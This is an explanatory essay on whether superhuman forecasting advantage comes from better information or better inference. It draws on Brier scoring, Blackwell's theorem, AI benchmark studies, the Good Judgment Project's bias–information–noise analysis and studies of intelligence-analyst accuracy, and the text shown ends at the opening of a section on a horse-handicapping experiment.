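# Information gathering versus better inference as the source of superhuman AI advantage

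## Information, inference and how to tell them apart

A forecaster, analyst or computer program can beat its rivals by having relevant facts they lack (an information advantage) or by drawing better conclusions from facts they share (an inference advantage). People call AI systems "superhuman" for having either advantage or both, but the remedies differ. Rivals and regulators can cancel an information advantage by sharing the facts or cutting off the supply. Neither step works against a system that draws better conclusions from public sources such as newspapers.

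Information comes through either access or search. Access means having the right, money or position to obtain facts that others cannot. Search means finding facts that are available to anyone who spends the time and effort.

Suppose several people on a street wonder whether the corner café will close before spring. The landlord knows that the owner has missed two months' rent: that is access. A neighbour looks up the café in the public company register and finds that its accounts are overdue. She has searched, and anybody else could have done it on a free evening. A retired restaurateur looks through the same window as every passer-by, counts the same four occupied tables on a Friday night, and works out that they cannot cover the wages. That is inference. (Access and search shade into each other at the expensive end. A fact that costs a fortune to dig up is open to everyone only in a formal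 sense.)

### Scoring a forecast

Judging how much each advantage improves forecasts requires a measure of accuracy. The usual measure for probabilities is the Brier score, the mean squared difference between forecasts and outcomes, where an event counts as 1 if it happens and 0 if it does not. A forecast of 70% scores (1 − 0.7)² = 0.09 if the event happens and 0.49 if it does not. Lower scores are better; perfect foresight scores 0, and always saying 50% scores 0.25. Forecasters get their best expected score by stating the probability they believe.

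Calibration is how closely a forecaster's stated probabilities match how often the events happen. When a calibrated forecaster gives each of many events a 70% chance, about 70% of them happen. Calibrated forecasts aren't necessarily accurate. Someone who gives heads a 50% chance on every toss of a fair coin is perfectly calibrated, but their forecasts don't help predict the result of any toss.

Suppose an event has even odds and an informant's tip about it is right 80% of the time. A calibrated forecaster who hears the tip says 80% or 20%, depending on which way it points, and has an average squared error (Brier score) of 0.8 × 0.04 + 0.2 × 0.64 = 0.160. An overconfident forecaster who hears the same tip says 99% or 1%. That forecaster's squared error is almost zero when the tip is right but 0.98 when it is wrong, which averages 0.196. Both have the same information, so the whole gap of 0.036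 comes from inference.

### When more evidence helps

In the early 1950s the statistician David Blackwell worked out when one source of evidence is better than another for every purpose. He called one source more informative than another if the second could be produced from the first by adding noise that does not depend on the truth, as a blurred photograph can be made from a sharp one. Blackwell proved that a perfect reasoner does at least as well, on average, with the more informative source in every decision problem. He also proved the converse, that a source at least as good in every decision problem must be more informative in this sense.

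A reasoner who uses evidence perfectly never does worse, on average, with more of it. *Comparing experiments in discounted problems* (2024) sets out the reason formally. Someone with a sharp photograph can always blur it and then do whatever someone with the blurred one would have done, so she need never do worse. In a single case, more evidence can still mislead anybody, as when a second tip contradicts a correct first one. Ranking sources this way also leaves many pairs unordered, with each source better for some decisions.

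*Designing Experiments for External Decision Makers* (Iqbal and Rainforth, 2026) stresses that the guarantee holds only for someone who always picks the best response to the evidence they have. The overconfident forecaster does not. With no tip, he says 50% and scores 0.25, where lower is better. Given a weak tip that is right 55% of the time, he says 99% or 1% and scores 0.441. The calibrated forecaster moves to 55% and improves slightly, to 0.2475. In this set-up, any single tip that is right less than about three-quarters of the time leaves the overconfident forecaster worse off than having no tip.

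Fixed rules of this kind turn the probability supported by the evidence into an action. Iqbal and Rainforth prove that extra information can never hurt such a rule if and only if its expected loss is a concave function of that probability. Further evidence may raise or lower the probability, and concavity means that the average loss across these possible results is never greater than the loss at the original probability.

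Extra information can also make forecasts worse when it is double-counted. *A Bayesian Framework for Human–AI Collaboration* (Amin, Bennouna and colleagues, 2026) models a person who has some evidence, receives a recommendation from an AI system, and treats the two as independent although both draw partly on the same sources. The benefit of the advice is the value of what is new in it minus a penalty for misusing it, and with enough overlap the penalty exceeds that value. In the tips example, two independent tips that agree justify a forecast of 94%. If the second informant is only repeating the first, a forecaster who still goes to 94% sees their score worsen from 0.160 to 0.180. If the second informant repeats the first in some cases and has independent knowledge in the rest, a forecaster who cannot tell which and always treats the tips as independent does worse by listening to the second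 informant once repeats exceed 68% of cases.

In *Combining Human Expertise with Artificial Intelligence*, Agarwal, Moehring and colleagues (2026) had 227 professional radiologists read chest X-rays with or without the patient's clinical history, and with or without predictions from an image-reading AI. They measured error against the pooled judgement of five chest specialists. Clinical history cut the radiologists' average error by 4.0%. The AI's predictions were more accurate than 78% of the radiologists. The radiologists shifted their estimates towards these predictions, but their accuracy did not improve on average. Confident predictions that a condition was absent improved accuracy, while uncertain predictions reduced it. In the model that best fits the data, radiologists give the AI's prediction too little weight and also treat it as independent of their own reading, though both come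 from the same X-ray. Someone who combined the prediction and their own reading properly would have outperformed 86% of the radiologists.

### The two-by-two test

The radiology experiment crosses two factors, but both are types of evidence. An experiment that separates information from inference has to vary the reasoner as well as the evidence. The basic design pairs each of two reasoners with each of two bodies of evidence and scores all four combinations.

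Two independent tips agree 68% of the time, and when they agree they are right 94% of the time. Both forecasters say 50% when the tips disagree. When the tips agree, the calibrated forecaster says 94% or 6%, and the overconfident one says 99% or 1%. The calibrated forecaster scores 0.118 and the overconfident one scores 0.119.

| Brier score | One tip | Two tips | Gain from the second tip |
|---|---|---|---|
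| Overconfident | 0.196 | 0.119 | 0.077 |
| Calibrated | 0.160 | 0.118 | 0.042 |
| Gain from calibration | 0.036 | under 0.002 | |

Better calibration reduces the overconfident forecaster's expected squared error by 0.036 with one tip but by only 0.0016 with two. He still forecasts 99% when the two tips agree, but the right probability is then 94% rather than 80%, so he overstates it by less. Iqbal and Rainforth's framework splits expected loss into the minimum the data allow and the loss added by using the data badly. Under squared error, the added loss is the average squared distance between the forecast and the right probability. This is (0.99 − 0.80)² = 0.036 with one tip and 0.68 × (0.99 − 0.941)² = 0.0016 with two, where 0.68 is the probability that the tips agree.

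How much of the improvement from 0.196 to 0.118 comes from information depends on which change is made first, and neither order is the correct one. If the overconfident forecaster gets the second tip before his calibration is fixed, information accounts for 0.077 of the 0.078, or nearly all of it. If his calibration is fixed first, inference accounts for 0.036 and information for the remaining 0.042.

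A standard way to divide the credit is the Shapley value from game theory, which averages what each contributor adds over all possible orders. Information's share is (0.077 + 0.042) / 2, or about 0.060, and inference's share is (0.036 + 0.002) / 2, or about 0.019. The two shares add up to the total, but the averaging is a convention for dividing a joint product. The four cells are more useful for deciding what to buy next, because they show that calibration training helps a forecaster with one tip a good deal but adds almost nothing for a forecaster with two.

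Better information and better inference substitute for each other in the tip example, but each can also multiply the other's effect. In *VELD-QA*, Sourati, Liu and colleagues (2026) asked nine AI models questions about long documents and varied what each model could see. Without the document, the small open model Gemma 3 12B scored 15.1% and Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 scored 21.4%. With exactly the pages that hold the answer, Gemma scored 39.1% and Opus 81.7%. The better model therefore scored about 6 points higher without the pages and 43 points higher with them. The Shapley split attributes about 42 points of the combined gain to the pages and 24 to the model. Like any test that swaps whole models, this one doesn't fully separate inference from information, because different models also remember different facts, so "reasoner" here includes some stored information.

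In the same experiment, Blackwell's guarantee failed in practice for five of the nine models, which did worse with the entire document than with three pages picked by a retrieval tool. The four strongest models did at least slightly better with the entire document. The models read long files in batches and then merged their findings, so the merging may have caused some of the loss.

Often one of the four cells is missing because there is no better reasoner to compare with, but theory can supply one. *The Rational Agent Benchmark for Data Visualization* (Wu, Guo and colleagues, 2023) calculates how a perfect reasoner would do with and without a piece of evidence, and places real people on that scale. One example is deciding whether to salt a car park before a possible frost, where salting needlessly loses 10 points and failing to salt before a freeze loses 100. A perfect reasoner who knows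 only the average risk of frost loses about 8.0 points a night, and one who sees the uncertainty in each night's forecast loses about 5.7. The forecast is worth at most 2.3 points a night, however well anyone charts it. A person who sees it and still loses more than 8.0 has used it so badly that they do worse than a perfect reasoner without it.

When researchers can't easily control the evidence a model sees, they can fix the pool it comes from. *BrowseComp-Plus* (2025) replaces the open web with a set collection of about 100,000 documents, some containing the needed evidence and many included as distractors, so that researchers can change the search tool and the language model one at a time. A cruder method is to sort the mistakes afterwards. Joren (2024), in *Sufficient Context*, checked whether the retrieved text contained enough to answer each question. The larger models of that time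 mostly failed when the text was insufficient, answering wrongly instead of abstaining, while smaller ones often failed even when it was sufficient.

Statisticians can fit a model that divides human forecasters' accuracy among bias, information and noise. Developers of AI forecasters usually run ablations, which remove one part of a system and measure how much worse it does. An ablation of the full system measures only what each part adds when the others are already present. For the calibrated forecaster with two tips, that would be 0.042 for information and under 0.002 for inference, leaving 0.034 of the improvement attributed to neither.

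### Where the line blurs

Choosing what to look for is reasoning that yields information, and it is a different skill from reasoning about what one has found. The neighbour who checked the company register first had to realise that overdue accounts would be telling. *QuestBench* (Li, Kim and Wang, 2025) gave language models problems with exactly one missing fact and asked them to pick the question that would supply it. For example, to work out how many eggs Janet has left after eating one, a model should ask how many she had at the start. Models of that generation, now long superseded, chose correctly over 80% of the time in school arithmetic but under 50% of the time in logic and planning puzzles, including puzzles they could solve when given every fact.

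Reasoning can also improve the search tool itself. AI research agents write out their thinking before each query, and *AgentIR* (2026) trains a retrieval model to read that thinking along with the query. The model finds relevant documents in BrowseComp-Plus substantially better than earlier retrievers that read only the query.

A sensible way to classify such cases is to ask what a rival would need to catch up. If giving the rival the documents would close the gap, the advantage at that moment was information, even though good reasoning produced it and may well produce the next advantage.

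The second case where the distinction blurs is harder, because a limited reasoner can hold data without knowing what follows from it. *A Theory of Usable Information Under Computational Constraints* (Xu, Zhao and colleagues, 2020) gives the example of intercepted messages in cipher. In Claude Shannon's classical information theory, the encrypted text carries as much information about the enemy's plans as the plain text, because someone with unlimited computing power could recover one from the other. But the encrypted text is worthless to an army that cannot break the cipher.

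Xu and colleagues therefore define usable information relative to a family of prediction methods that the observer can run. It is the amount by which access to the data lowers the best prediction error those methods can achieve, measured on a logarithmic scale. If the family contains every possible method, the definition matches Shannon's. If it contains only feasible methods, computation alone can increase usable information, and decryption is the clearest example. This cannot happen in Shannon's theory, where processing data never adds information about the thing being predicted.

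*From Entropy to Epiplexity* (Finzi, Qiu and colleagues, 2026) extends the idea. Among all programs that run within a time limit, it looks for the one that gives the shortest total description of a dataset, which is the program's own length plus the bits still needed to record the data with its help. The program's length is the "epiplexity", the structure that an observer with that much computing power can extract. The remaining bits are what looks random to that observer. With more computing power, an observer can typically find structure in some of what had looked random.

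Finzi and colleagues illustrate this with experiments on cellular automata, rows of black and white cells in which each cell's next colour depends only on its current colour and those of its two neighbours. They trained language models to predict a row of 64 cells after 48 steps under three different rules. The models learned the pattern almost at once under one rule, made no progress under another, and kept improving under the third as they used more computing power. Each rule fits on a single line, and a reasoner with unlimited computing power who knew the rules would find all three tasks equally trivial.

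AlphaZero, DeepMind's board-game program, is the most important example of this for superhuman performance. It learned chess from the rules and from games against itself, without studying human games. Anyone who knows the rules has, in Shannon's sense, all the information AlphaZero started with, so its superiority counts as inference under the two-by-two test. Yet a human player can learn what it worked out, about openings or the value of a piece in a given position, as a set of facts. Similarly, whoever breaks the cipher has an inference advantage over everyone else who intercepted the messages, but once the plain text is on paper, whoever steals the paper has an information advantage.

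## Superforecasters: what made them more accurate

A superforecaster is someone who finished in the top 2% of a large forecasting tournament, or whom organisers later selected for a similar record. The first superforecasters were volunteers working from public sources, so if they knew more than the other volunteers, they mostly got that knowledge by searching. The data from their tournament are good enough to test whether they did know more or mainly made better use of information available to everyone.

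### The tournament

Between 2011 and 2015, the Intelligence Advanced Research Projects Activity (IARPA), which funds research for the US intelligence agencies, sponsored a contest in which five university-based groups forecast the same world events. The questions included whether Serbia would become an official candidate for European Union membership by the end of 2011 and whether North Korea would test a nuclear device before April 2012. The Good Judgment Project, led by the psychologists Philip Tetlock and Barbara Mellers, won. Its volunteers chose which questions to answer and could revise their forecasts until a question closed. Kokotajlo (2019), in *Evidence on good forecasting practices from the Good Judgment Project*, reports that the project beat IARPA's control group by 60% in the first year and 78% in the second.

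The project also ran randomized experiments on its volunteers. Some got about an hour of training in probability, in which they learned to start from how often similar events had happened before, average several estimates and beware of overconfidence. Mellers told Knowledge at Wharton, the business school's magazine, that the researchers had not expected the training to have any effect. Other volunteers worked in online teams of about 15, whose members could share articles and argue but entered their own forecasts.

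The third intervention was "tracking", named after the school practice of grouping pupils by ability. At the end of each year, the project took the top 2% of forecasters and let them work together in elite teams. The project didn't assign people to these teams at random, so comparing them with other forecasters mixes the effect of selection with the effect of working with other top forecasters.

Luck cannot explain most of the superforecasters' success. Kokotajlo reports that about 70% of them kept their status from one year to the next, and that their forecasts 300 days ahead were more accurate than regular forecasters' at 100 days. The project as a whole also scored 25% or 30% better than a prediction market of intelligence analysts who had classified information. Superforecasters have since become the usual human benchmark for AI forecasters, and *The copier line* (Dominus, 2026) examines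 a July 2026 report that AI models have matched them.

### Two coins

*Bias, Information, Noise* (Satopää, Salikhov and colleagues, including Tetlock and Mellers, 2021) tries to explain why each intervention worked. Its "BIN" model splits forecasting error into bias (systematic error in one direction), noise (variation in forecasts unrelated to what happens) and a lack of information.

They start with a toy example in which a researcher tosses a fair coin twice and asks for the probability of two heads. Someone who sees neither toss should say 25%. A forecaster who sees the first toss says 50% after heads and 0% after tails. Her forecasts average 0.25, so she has no bias. Their variance is 0.0625, which equals their covariance with the outcome (1 for two heads, 0 otherwise), so all the variation in her forecasts is information about the outcome.

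A second forecaster hears the results of two tosses but doesn't know that one of them comes from an unrelated coin. He says 100% if both are heads and 0% otherwise. His forecasts also average 0.25, and their covariance with the outcome is still 0.0625, but noise adds 0.125 to their variance, raising it to 0.1875.

The two forecasters have the same amount of information, yet his average Brier score is 0.25 and hers is 0.125. He even does worse than someone who sees nothing and says 25% every time, who scores 0.1875. A forecaster who sees the first toss but wrongly believes that the coin lands heads 60% of the time is biased. She says 60% or 0%, so her forecasts average 30% instead of 25%. Here the bias worsens her score only slightly, to 0.13.

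### The BIN model step by step

Real questions require a more general version of the model because probabilities can't go below 0 or above 1. Near those limits, a large bias leaves little room for noise, so the two become hard to separate. Satopää and colleagues therefore measure everything on a hidden scale with no limits.

Suppose every past or future fact bearing on an event pushes it towards happening or not happening. The event happens if the sum of these pushes, T, is above zero. T follows a bell curve with a variance of 1 and an average determined by how often such events happen. The researchers coded every question so that "yes" meant a change from the status quo. Change occurred in about 19% of cases, which puts the average of T at about −0.88.

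The forecaster never sees T. She has her own reading of the evidence, R, which also follows a bell curve. Three parameters describe how R relates to T:

- Bias: μ = mean(R) − mean(T)
- Information: γ = Cov(R, T), which runs from 0 for total ignorance to 1 for omniscience
- Noise: δ = Var(R) − Cov(R, T)

She then turns her reading, R, into a probability that T is above zero. If she thinks the reading is free of bias and noise, her remaining uncertainty about T has a variance of 1 − γ, and her probability is Φ(R / √(1 − γ)), where Φ(x) is the share of a standard bell curve that lies below x.

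A forecaster who knew exactly how biased and noisy her readings were would correct for it by pulling her forecasts towards the base rate. Her forecasts would then look just like those of an unbiased, noise-free person with less information, namely γ² / (γ + δ). The paper estimates γ at 0.34 and δ at 0.91 for untrained individuals. If they had corrected for their errors perfectly, they would have looked like noise-free forecasters with information of only 0.09, and nobody could have used a record of forecasts and outcomes to tell the two apart.

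The researchers assume that forecasters are unaware of their own bias and noise. They argue that forecasters can improve their Brier scores by removing any error they know about, so the errors that remain should be ones they haven't noticed. This assumption is plausible, but it affects the result. A modest forecaster who knows that her sources are poor and stays close to the base rate will be classed as ill-informed rather than noisy.

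In the model, "noise" includes overconfidence as well as inconsistency, because forecasts that are too extreme vary more than the evidence warrants. The overconfident forecaster in the earlier tips example is perfectly consistent but still noisy in this sense.

The last step divides the credit for an improvement among the three parameters using the Shapley value, which averages each parameter's contribution over the six orders in which they could change. In an extreme example from the researchers, a forecaster starts out knowing nothing and says 0% or 100% at random, for a Brier score of 0.5, and ends up always right. If he gains the information first, his score doesn't improve until the noise is removed. If he loses the noise first, he says 50% and scores 0.25, and gaining the information then lowers his score to 0. On average, noise reduction gets three-quarters of the credit, even though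 he started with no information.

### Where the gains came from

Satopää and colleagues fitted the model to yes-or-no questions that were open for at most 180 days, using the forecasts in effect 30 days before each question resolved. They report each component as a percentage of the comparison group's Brier score. The table shows these percentages converted to rounded shares of the gain.

| Comparison | Actual Brier score | Bias | Information | Noise |
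|---|---|---|---|---|
| Training, for individuals | 0.21 → 0.19 | 11% | 0% | 89% |
| Training, for teams | 0.18 → 0.16 | 7% | 11% | 82% |
| Teaming, for untrained people | 0.22 → 0.18 | 26% | 14% | 59% |
| Teaming, for trained people | 0.19 → 0.14 | 34% | 21% | 45% |
| Trained teams against superforecasters | 0.14 → 0.08 | 30% | 19% | 51% |
| Untrained individuals against superforecasters | 0.19 → 0.08 | 32% | 17% | 50% |

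Noise reduction is the largest factor in every row of the table. The researchers had designed the training to correct biases, but it barely changed bias and, for people working alone, had no detectable effect on information. They suspect it taught people to be more careful with numbers, for instance by recognizing that 95% means odds of 19 to 1 and 90% only 9 to 1. Teams also reduced noise by catching simple mistakes. Mellers recalled that if somebody entered 20% and seemed to mean 80%, a teammate might ask whether they had flipped the scale.

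People with erratic forecasts rarely finish in the top 2%, so selecting superforecasters for accuracy was bound to produce a group with little noise. Selection did not guarantee that they would also have so much more information. The estimate of γ rises from 0.32 for untrained individuals to 0.60 for superforecasters, while noise falls from 1.02 to 0.28 and bias from 0.36 to −0.09.

Information nearly doubles but accounts for only a sixth of the improvement in accuracy. To see why, we can put these estimates into the paper's formula for the expected Brier score and fill in a two-by-two comparison of information and the quality of the reasoner, which is represented by bias and noise.

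| Modelled Brier score | Untrained individuals' information | Superforecasters' information | Gain from information |
|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained individuals' bias and noise | 0.245 | 0.229 | 0.016 |
| Superforecasters' bias and noise | 0.155 | 0.130 | 0.025 |
| Gain from less bias and noise | 0.090 | 0.099 | |

The model overstates both groups' errors, since the actual scores were 0.19 and 0.08, but its estimate of the gap between them is about right. Superforecasters' information reduces error 50% more for someone with their discipline than for an untrained individual. Even so, giving discipline to someone who already has the information reduces error about four times as much as giving the information to someone who already has the discipline, so information's share would be low even without the averaging.

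The sources of superforecasters' advantage changed as a question's resolution date approached. Two months before the date, they were more accurate than trained teams because their forecasts had less noise and less bias, while the two groups differed little in information. Closer to the date, superforecasters also had more information. Ordinary teams showed the same pattern when compared with individuals, reducing bias more when the date was far off and gaining more information when it was near. This pattern would be expected if teammates shared news as it came in.

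In about the last ten days, the superforecasters became more biased than the regular teams because they put too little probability on late surprises. Satopää and colleagues suspect they were trying to win. Someone who believes an event has a 5% chance but forecasts 0.5% gets a slightly better score 19 times in 20. Her expected score is worse, at 0.0495 instead of 0.0475, but the lower forecast may give her the best chance of finishing first.

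### Averages and markets

If noise is the main problem, averaging many people's forecasts should help a lot, since random errors cancel. Satopää, Salikhov and colleagues, in *Decomposing the Effects of Crowd-Wisdom Aggregators*, applied the same model to ways of combining forecasts. Averaging the probabilities of untrained individuals improved their Brier score by about 0.07 by reducing noise, but worsened it by about 0.02 by increasing bias and losing information.

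The bias arises because an average of probabilities tends to be too close to 50%. Converting each probability to the model's unbounded scale before averaging largely fixes this. The loss of information is a more basic problem, because averaging treats all disagreement as error, even when one person disagrees because she knows something. Averaging the café landlord's forecast with those of ten passers-by loses most of what she knows about the missed rent.

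Prediction markets, in which people bet on events and the price serves as the forecast, do better on this point. A landlord who knows about the missed rent can keep betting until the price reflects it. In the tournament's second year, markets reduced bias and noise, pooled information, and improved accuracy more than any statistical method that used no past results. The comparison uses only one year's data, so the exact sizes of these effects are uncertain.

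Simply averaging superforecasters' forecasts worked about as well as more elaborate ways of combining them, except close to the resolution date. The researchers infer that the superforecasters' remaining disagreements were mostly noise and that hardly anyone on the elite teams had useful facts that their teammates lacked.

### Finding more or reading better

All of this depends on the model's definition of "information", which is only the covariance between a person's reading of the evidence and what decides the outcome. A forecaster could have the same high γ because she reads Serbian newspapers that nobody else opens or because she notices something in a wire story that everybody has read. The model does not distinguish between these cases, although sharing what she read would eliminate her lead only in the first.

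The other two components have the reverse problem. In the coin example, the second forecaster's noise would vanish if he learned one fact, which toss counted. Satopää and colleagues also ran a pilot study in which people predicted the moves of computer players in a repeated game. Showing people about twice as many rounds was meant to raise their information, and randomly altering some of the moves they saw was meant to raise their noise. The model's estimates reflected both changes, even though the altered moves had worsened people's data rather than their reasoning.

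Reducing bias can also require looking up facts. For example, to know how often the status quo changes, a forecaster has to look up how often the UN Security Council imposes arms embargoes. Trained volunteers could tag their explanations with the techniques they used, and Kokotajlo notes that only one technique, comparing the event with a class of similar past events, was associated with significantly better forecasts. Facts may therefore have contributed more or less than the 17% to 19% that the model attributes to superforecasters' information.

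Forecasters' behavior offers limited evidence about what made some of them more accurate. In *The Psychology of Intelligence Analysis*, Mellers, Stone and colleagues (2015) studied 743 volunteers over two years and 199 questions. The best predictor of accuracy was how often people updated their forecasts, with a correlation of 0.49. Deliberation time and working in a team each had a correlation of 0.30, and intelligence and political knowledge each had one of 0.22. The typical volunteer rarely updated, averaging 1.58 forecasts per question.

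Frequent updating suggests that someone is following the news, though the researchers did not measure what people read. When the researchers scored only each person's first forecast on a question, the link between updating and accuracy disappeared, while the links with intelligence, knowledge, training and teamwork remained strong. Frequent updaters evidently gained their advantage later, as events unfolded, which looks like the result of gathering information. The other links suggest better inference, or facts people already knew.

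*Small steps to accuracy* (Atanasov, Witkowski and colleagues, 2020) analyzed more than 400,000 forecasts from the tournament and found that the better forecasters changed their minds in small steps. Good forecasters tend to combine frequent search for new information with inference, revising a forecast only as far as the news justifies.

The amount of reading seems to have mattered less. According to Life Itself's *Notes on Tetlock and Gardner's Superforecasting*, a summary of Tetlock's popular book, many good forecasters did not spend much time reading, and the quality and variety of their sources mattered more. But the Association for Psychological Science's *Superforecasters* reports that elite teams shared more relevant news and asked each other more questions than other groups did. Sharing news takes little effort per person, since a dozen people can use an article that one of them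 found.

The choice of questions also reduced the value of specialised facts. IARPA wanted to measure something like general reasoning ability, separate from expert knowledge, so it asked about topics ranging from bond yields to Arctic sea ice, and nobody could specialise in all of them. In a tournament on Serbian politics alone, information might well have accounted for more of the superforecasters' advantage.

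Older evidence suggests that specialist knowledge adds little to political forecasts. *Expert Political Judgment* (2005), Tetlock's study of expert predictions collected from 1987 to 2003, found that specialists were no more accurate within their field than well-read experts from other fields, although both groups beat undergraduates who had only a short briefing. Some knowledge helped, but further knowledge soon stopped improving accuracy. How people thought made more difference. "Foxes", who drew on many small ideas, did better than "hedgehogs", who explained everything with one big one.

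Tetlock's study did not compare specialists with proven forecasters, because nobody had yet identified any. *Comparing top forecasters and domain experts*, a review of later research, reports that one of its contributors set the study aside for that reason.

The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament came closer to a direct test. In 2022 it brought together 169 superforecasters and experts on artificial intelligence, climate change, nuclear war or pandemics. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* compares their forecasts on 38 questions that had resolved by mid-2025. The two groups were about equally accurate, and both did much better than educated members of the public.

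A tie could mean that the experts' extra facts and the superforecasters' better judgement cancelled out. It could also mean that neither group had much that the other lacked, especially since the tournament gave people a reason to share what they knew by rewarding them for persuading one another. With only 38 questions, a modest difference could easily have gone unnoticed. The errors favour the second explanation, since both groups underestimated progress in AI and overestimated improvements in climate technology. If the experts had decisive facts about their own fields, they should have avoided some of the superforecasters' mistakes.

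## Intelligence analysts: what secret information adds

The superforecasters were volunteers who worked from public sources. Intelligence analysts can read the same sources, and they also see intercepted messages, satellite photographs and reports from spies. If the superforecasters still forecast better, then either the secrets are worth little for forecasting or the analysts use them badly. The relevant study supports a much weaker conclusion than the claim people usually cite, which is that superforecasters beat analysts with classified information by about 30%.

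### Where the 30% came from

The figure first appeared in *More Chatter Than Needed*, a column by David Ignatius in The Washington Post on 1 November 2013. An unnamed participant in the Good Judgment Project had told him that its top forecasters did about 30% better than the average for analysts who could read intercepts and other secret data. Philip Tetlock added that too much information can overwhelm analysts and make their forecasts worse. Edward Snowden had recently leaked documents on the National Security Agency's surveillance, and Ignatius used the finding to argue that the agency was collecting more than it could use well.

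Later writers traced the figure to an unpublished 2015 paper by Seth Goldstein, a programme manager at IARPA, and colleagues. It covers 139 questions that ran from autumn 2013 to early summer 2014, so Ignatius cannot have seen its final results. Urtubey De Césaris and Koehler, who work for Good Judgment, the company that grew out of the project, say fewer than 20% of the questions had closed when his column appeared. They wonder whether he saw figures from the previous year.

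Goldstein and colleagues compared two crowds. One consisted of US government analysts, who traded points instead of money in a prediction market open only to them on a classified network. The other consisted of the project's volunteers who entered probabilities instead of trading. Superforecasters were a small minority of these volunteers, and no pool in the study consisted only of superforecasters.

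To combine the volunteers' forecasts, the researchers used an algorithm called All Surveys Logit. It took the latest forecasts from selected people and gave more weight to those with good records, relevant expertise or promising psychological test results. It then pushed the combined forecast away from 50% to offset the usual caution of averages. The result had 34.7% less error than the analysts' market, scoring 0.15 against 0.23. (The project usually used Brier's original scale, which runs to 2 instead of 1, so these scores are probably not comparable with those in the earlier tables.)

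### What the comparison leaves open

The analysts' market used no such algorithm, so Arb, the research consultancy that produced *Comparing top forecasters and domain experts*, looked at how the volunteers did when their forecasts were pooled in other ways. *Can Policymakers Trust Forecasters?* (2023), which Arb's founders wrote for the Washington think tank IFP, gives the figure for a direct comparison between the two groups' markets.

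| How the volunteers' forecasts were pooled | Error compared with the analysts' market |
|---|---|
| Weighting algorithm | 34.7% lower |
| Prediction market | About 10% lower, not statistically significant |
| Simple average | Notably higher |

The volunteers could be well ahead of the analysts, about level with them or behind them, depending on how the comparison is calculated. The middle row fits a remark, quoted by Kokotajlo, that the project's lead over the classified market was about the same as the superforecasters' lead over the project's own public market. This suggests that the two markets were about equally good.

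Goldstein and colleagues also picked the algorithm from about twenty after seeing the results. Several of the others came within 2% of it, which limits how much this choice matters.

A tie between the markets would still be surprising, because only the analysts had secret information. But the comparison covers only two of the four cells in the two-by-two test: volunteers with public information, and analysts with both public and secret information. Nobody gave the volunteers the secret information or asked the analysts to forecast without it. The secret information may therefore have added almost nothing on these questions, or it may have helped a good deal while the volunteers made up the difference by forecasting better.

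The two crowds differed in other ways too. The volunteers received gift cards worth $150 for a year's work. The analysts chose their own questions, so an expert on the Horn of Africa may have been trading on the price of the rouble. Classified markets also have few traders, so their prices are slow to reflect what any one trader knows. People tend to give a fact more weight when it is secret, whatever its quality. An analyst who does this will overreact to a weak intercept, as did the overconfident forecaster who did worse with a weak tip than with none.

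The scoring method probably hurt the volunteers. It averaged each forecaster's error over the days a question was open, then weighted all questions equally. If an event happened on the third day and closed the question, those three days counted as much as six months on another question. Forecasters could therefore improve their expected score by exaggerating the chance of anything that might happen early. The markets' scoring rule gave no such incentive.

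The choice of questions may have mattered most. IARPA could only ask volunteers about things it was willing to discuss in public and could settle from public reports, so a single intercept would probably have answered few of the questions.

### How accurate are analysts' reports?

Analysts put most intelligence forecasts in written reports rather than on prediction markets, which makes the forecasts hard to score. Stratman, Patel and Scannell (2023), in *Improving Intelligence Analysis*, explain that analysts write "likely" instead of 70%, often describe the event vaguely, and have no central office that matches forecasts with outcomes. Friedman and Zeckhauser, in *Why Assessing Estimative Accuracy is Feasible and Desirable*, point out that many officials think critics generalise unfairly from a handful of famous failures, but that nobody can tell whether those officials are right without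 systematic scoring.

Stastny and Lehner (2018) managed to score 99 forecasts from 41 highly regarded US intelligence reports. They turned each forecast into a question with a checkable answer and posted it on the classified market. Five experienced analysts then read the reports and estimated the probability that the reports implied for each question. On average, the market's probabilities missed the outcome by 30 percentage points, and the reports' implied probabilities missed it by 42.

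The market had fresher news, because its questions opened between 13 and 237 days after the reports came out. But when the readers adjusted the reports' forecasts for recent events, the average miss fell only to 39 points. The market's lead was also smaller after long delays than after short ones, the opposite of what one would expect if fresher news explained the lead.

Mandel (2019), in *Too soon to tell if the US intelligence community prediction market is more accurate*, doubts that the readers' numbers measured the reports at all. Each reader had first given a personal forecast, and the probability they then attributed to the report tended to resemble it. Readers who were poor forecasters themselves also made the reports look poor. Across the five readers, the correlation between the two sets of scores was 0.98. Mandel's reanalysis gives these Brier scores:

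| Forecast | Brier score |
|---|---|
| Readers' own, before reading the report | 0.194 |
| Attributed to the report | 0.252 |
| Attributed to the report, adjusted for recent events | 0.238 |
| Classified market | 0.188 |
| Readers' own, after reading the report | 0.150 |

Analysts working alone did about as well as the market, so the study is weak evidence for the wisdom of crowds. The readers' average score improved after they read the reports, though they became more accurate in only 113 cases and less accurate in 91, a split that could be chance. In 37 cases a reader moved away from the report's forecast. One, for instance, cut a forecast from 60% to 25% after reading a report that seemed to imply 75%. The readers were right to move away in 32 of the 37 cases. They evidently found useful facts or arguments in the reports, even though the reports' authors had drawn the wrong conclusion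 from them.

Both the reports and the market overestimated how likely events were. Of 24 forecasts in which a report seemed to imply a probability of about 70%, only 8 came true. The typical gap between stated probabilities and actual frequencies was 31 percentage points for the reports and 22 for the market, based on a calibration index that averages the squared gaps (0.097 and 0.047, respectively).

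Canadian analysts did much better. Mandel and Barnes (2014) scored 1,514 forecasts from Canadian strategic intelligence reports, using numerical probabilities the analysts had assigned. The calibration index was 0.016, which means the stated probabilities typically differed from the observed frequencies by about 13 percentage points. The analysts were also good at distinguishing events that would happen from those that would not. Their main fault was underconfidence, especially on harder questions and those most important to policy. Mandel suggests that analysts who must answer for their mistakes hedge more when the stakes are high.

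Underconfidence is easy to correct. Mandel and Barnes showed that moving the probabilities further from 50% after the fact removed much of it, which improved inference without new secret information. The American and Canadian results are compatible because the questions differed in difficulty, and Stastny and Lehner thought theirs unusually hard. Neither study measures what secret sources added. Agencies have been slow to build scoring into their routine work. In May 2026, Stebbins, Dictus and Gistaro were still explaining to analysts, in *Aligning Forecasting Methods to Support Intelligence Community Analytic Tradecraft*, how numerical forecasting could fit alongside established methods such as scenario planning.

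### Forty facts about a horse

In the early 1970s, the psychologist Paul Slovic ran a small experiment that varied how much information the same eight people had. They were experienced handicappers, who predict horse races for betting. Richards Heuer, a CIA veteran, retold the experiment in *Psychology of Intelligence Analysis* (1999) because he thought his colleagues relied too much on collecting more information.

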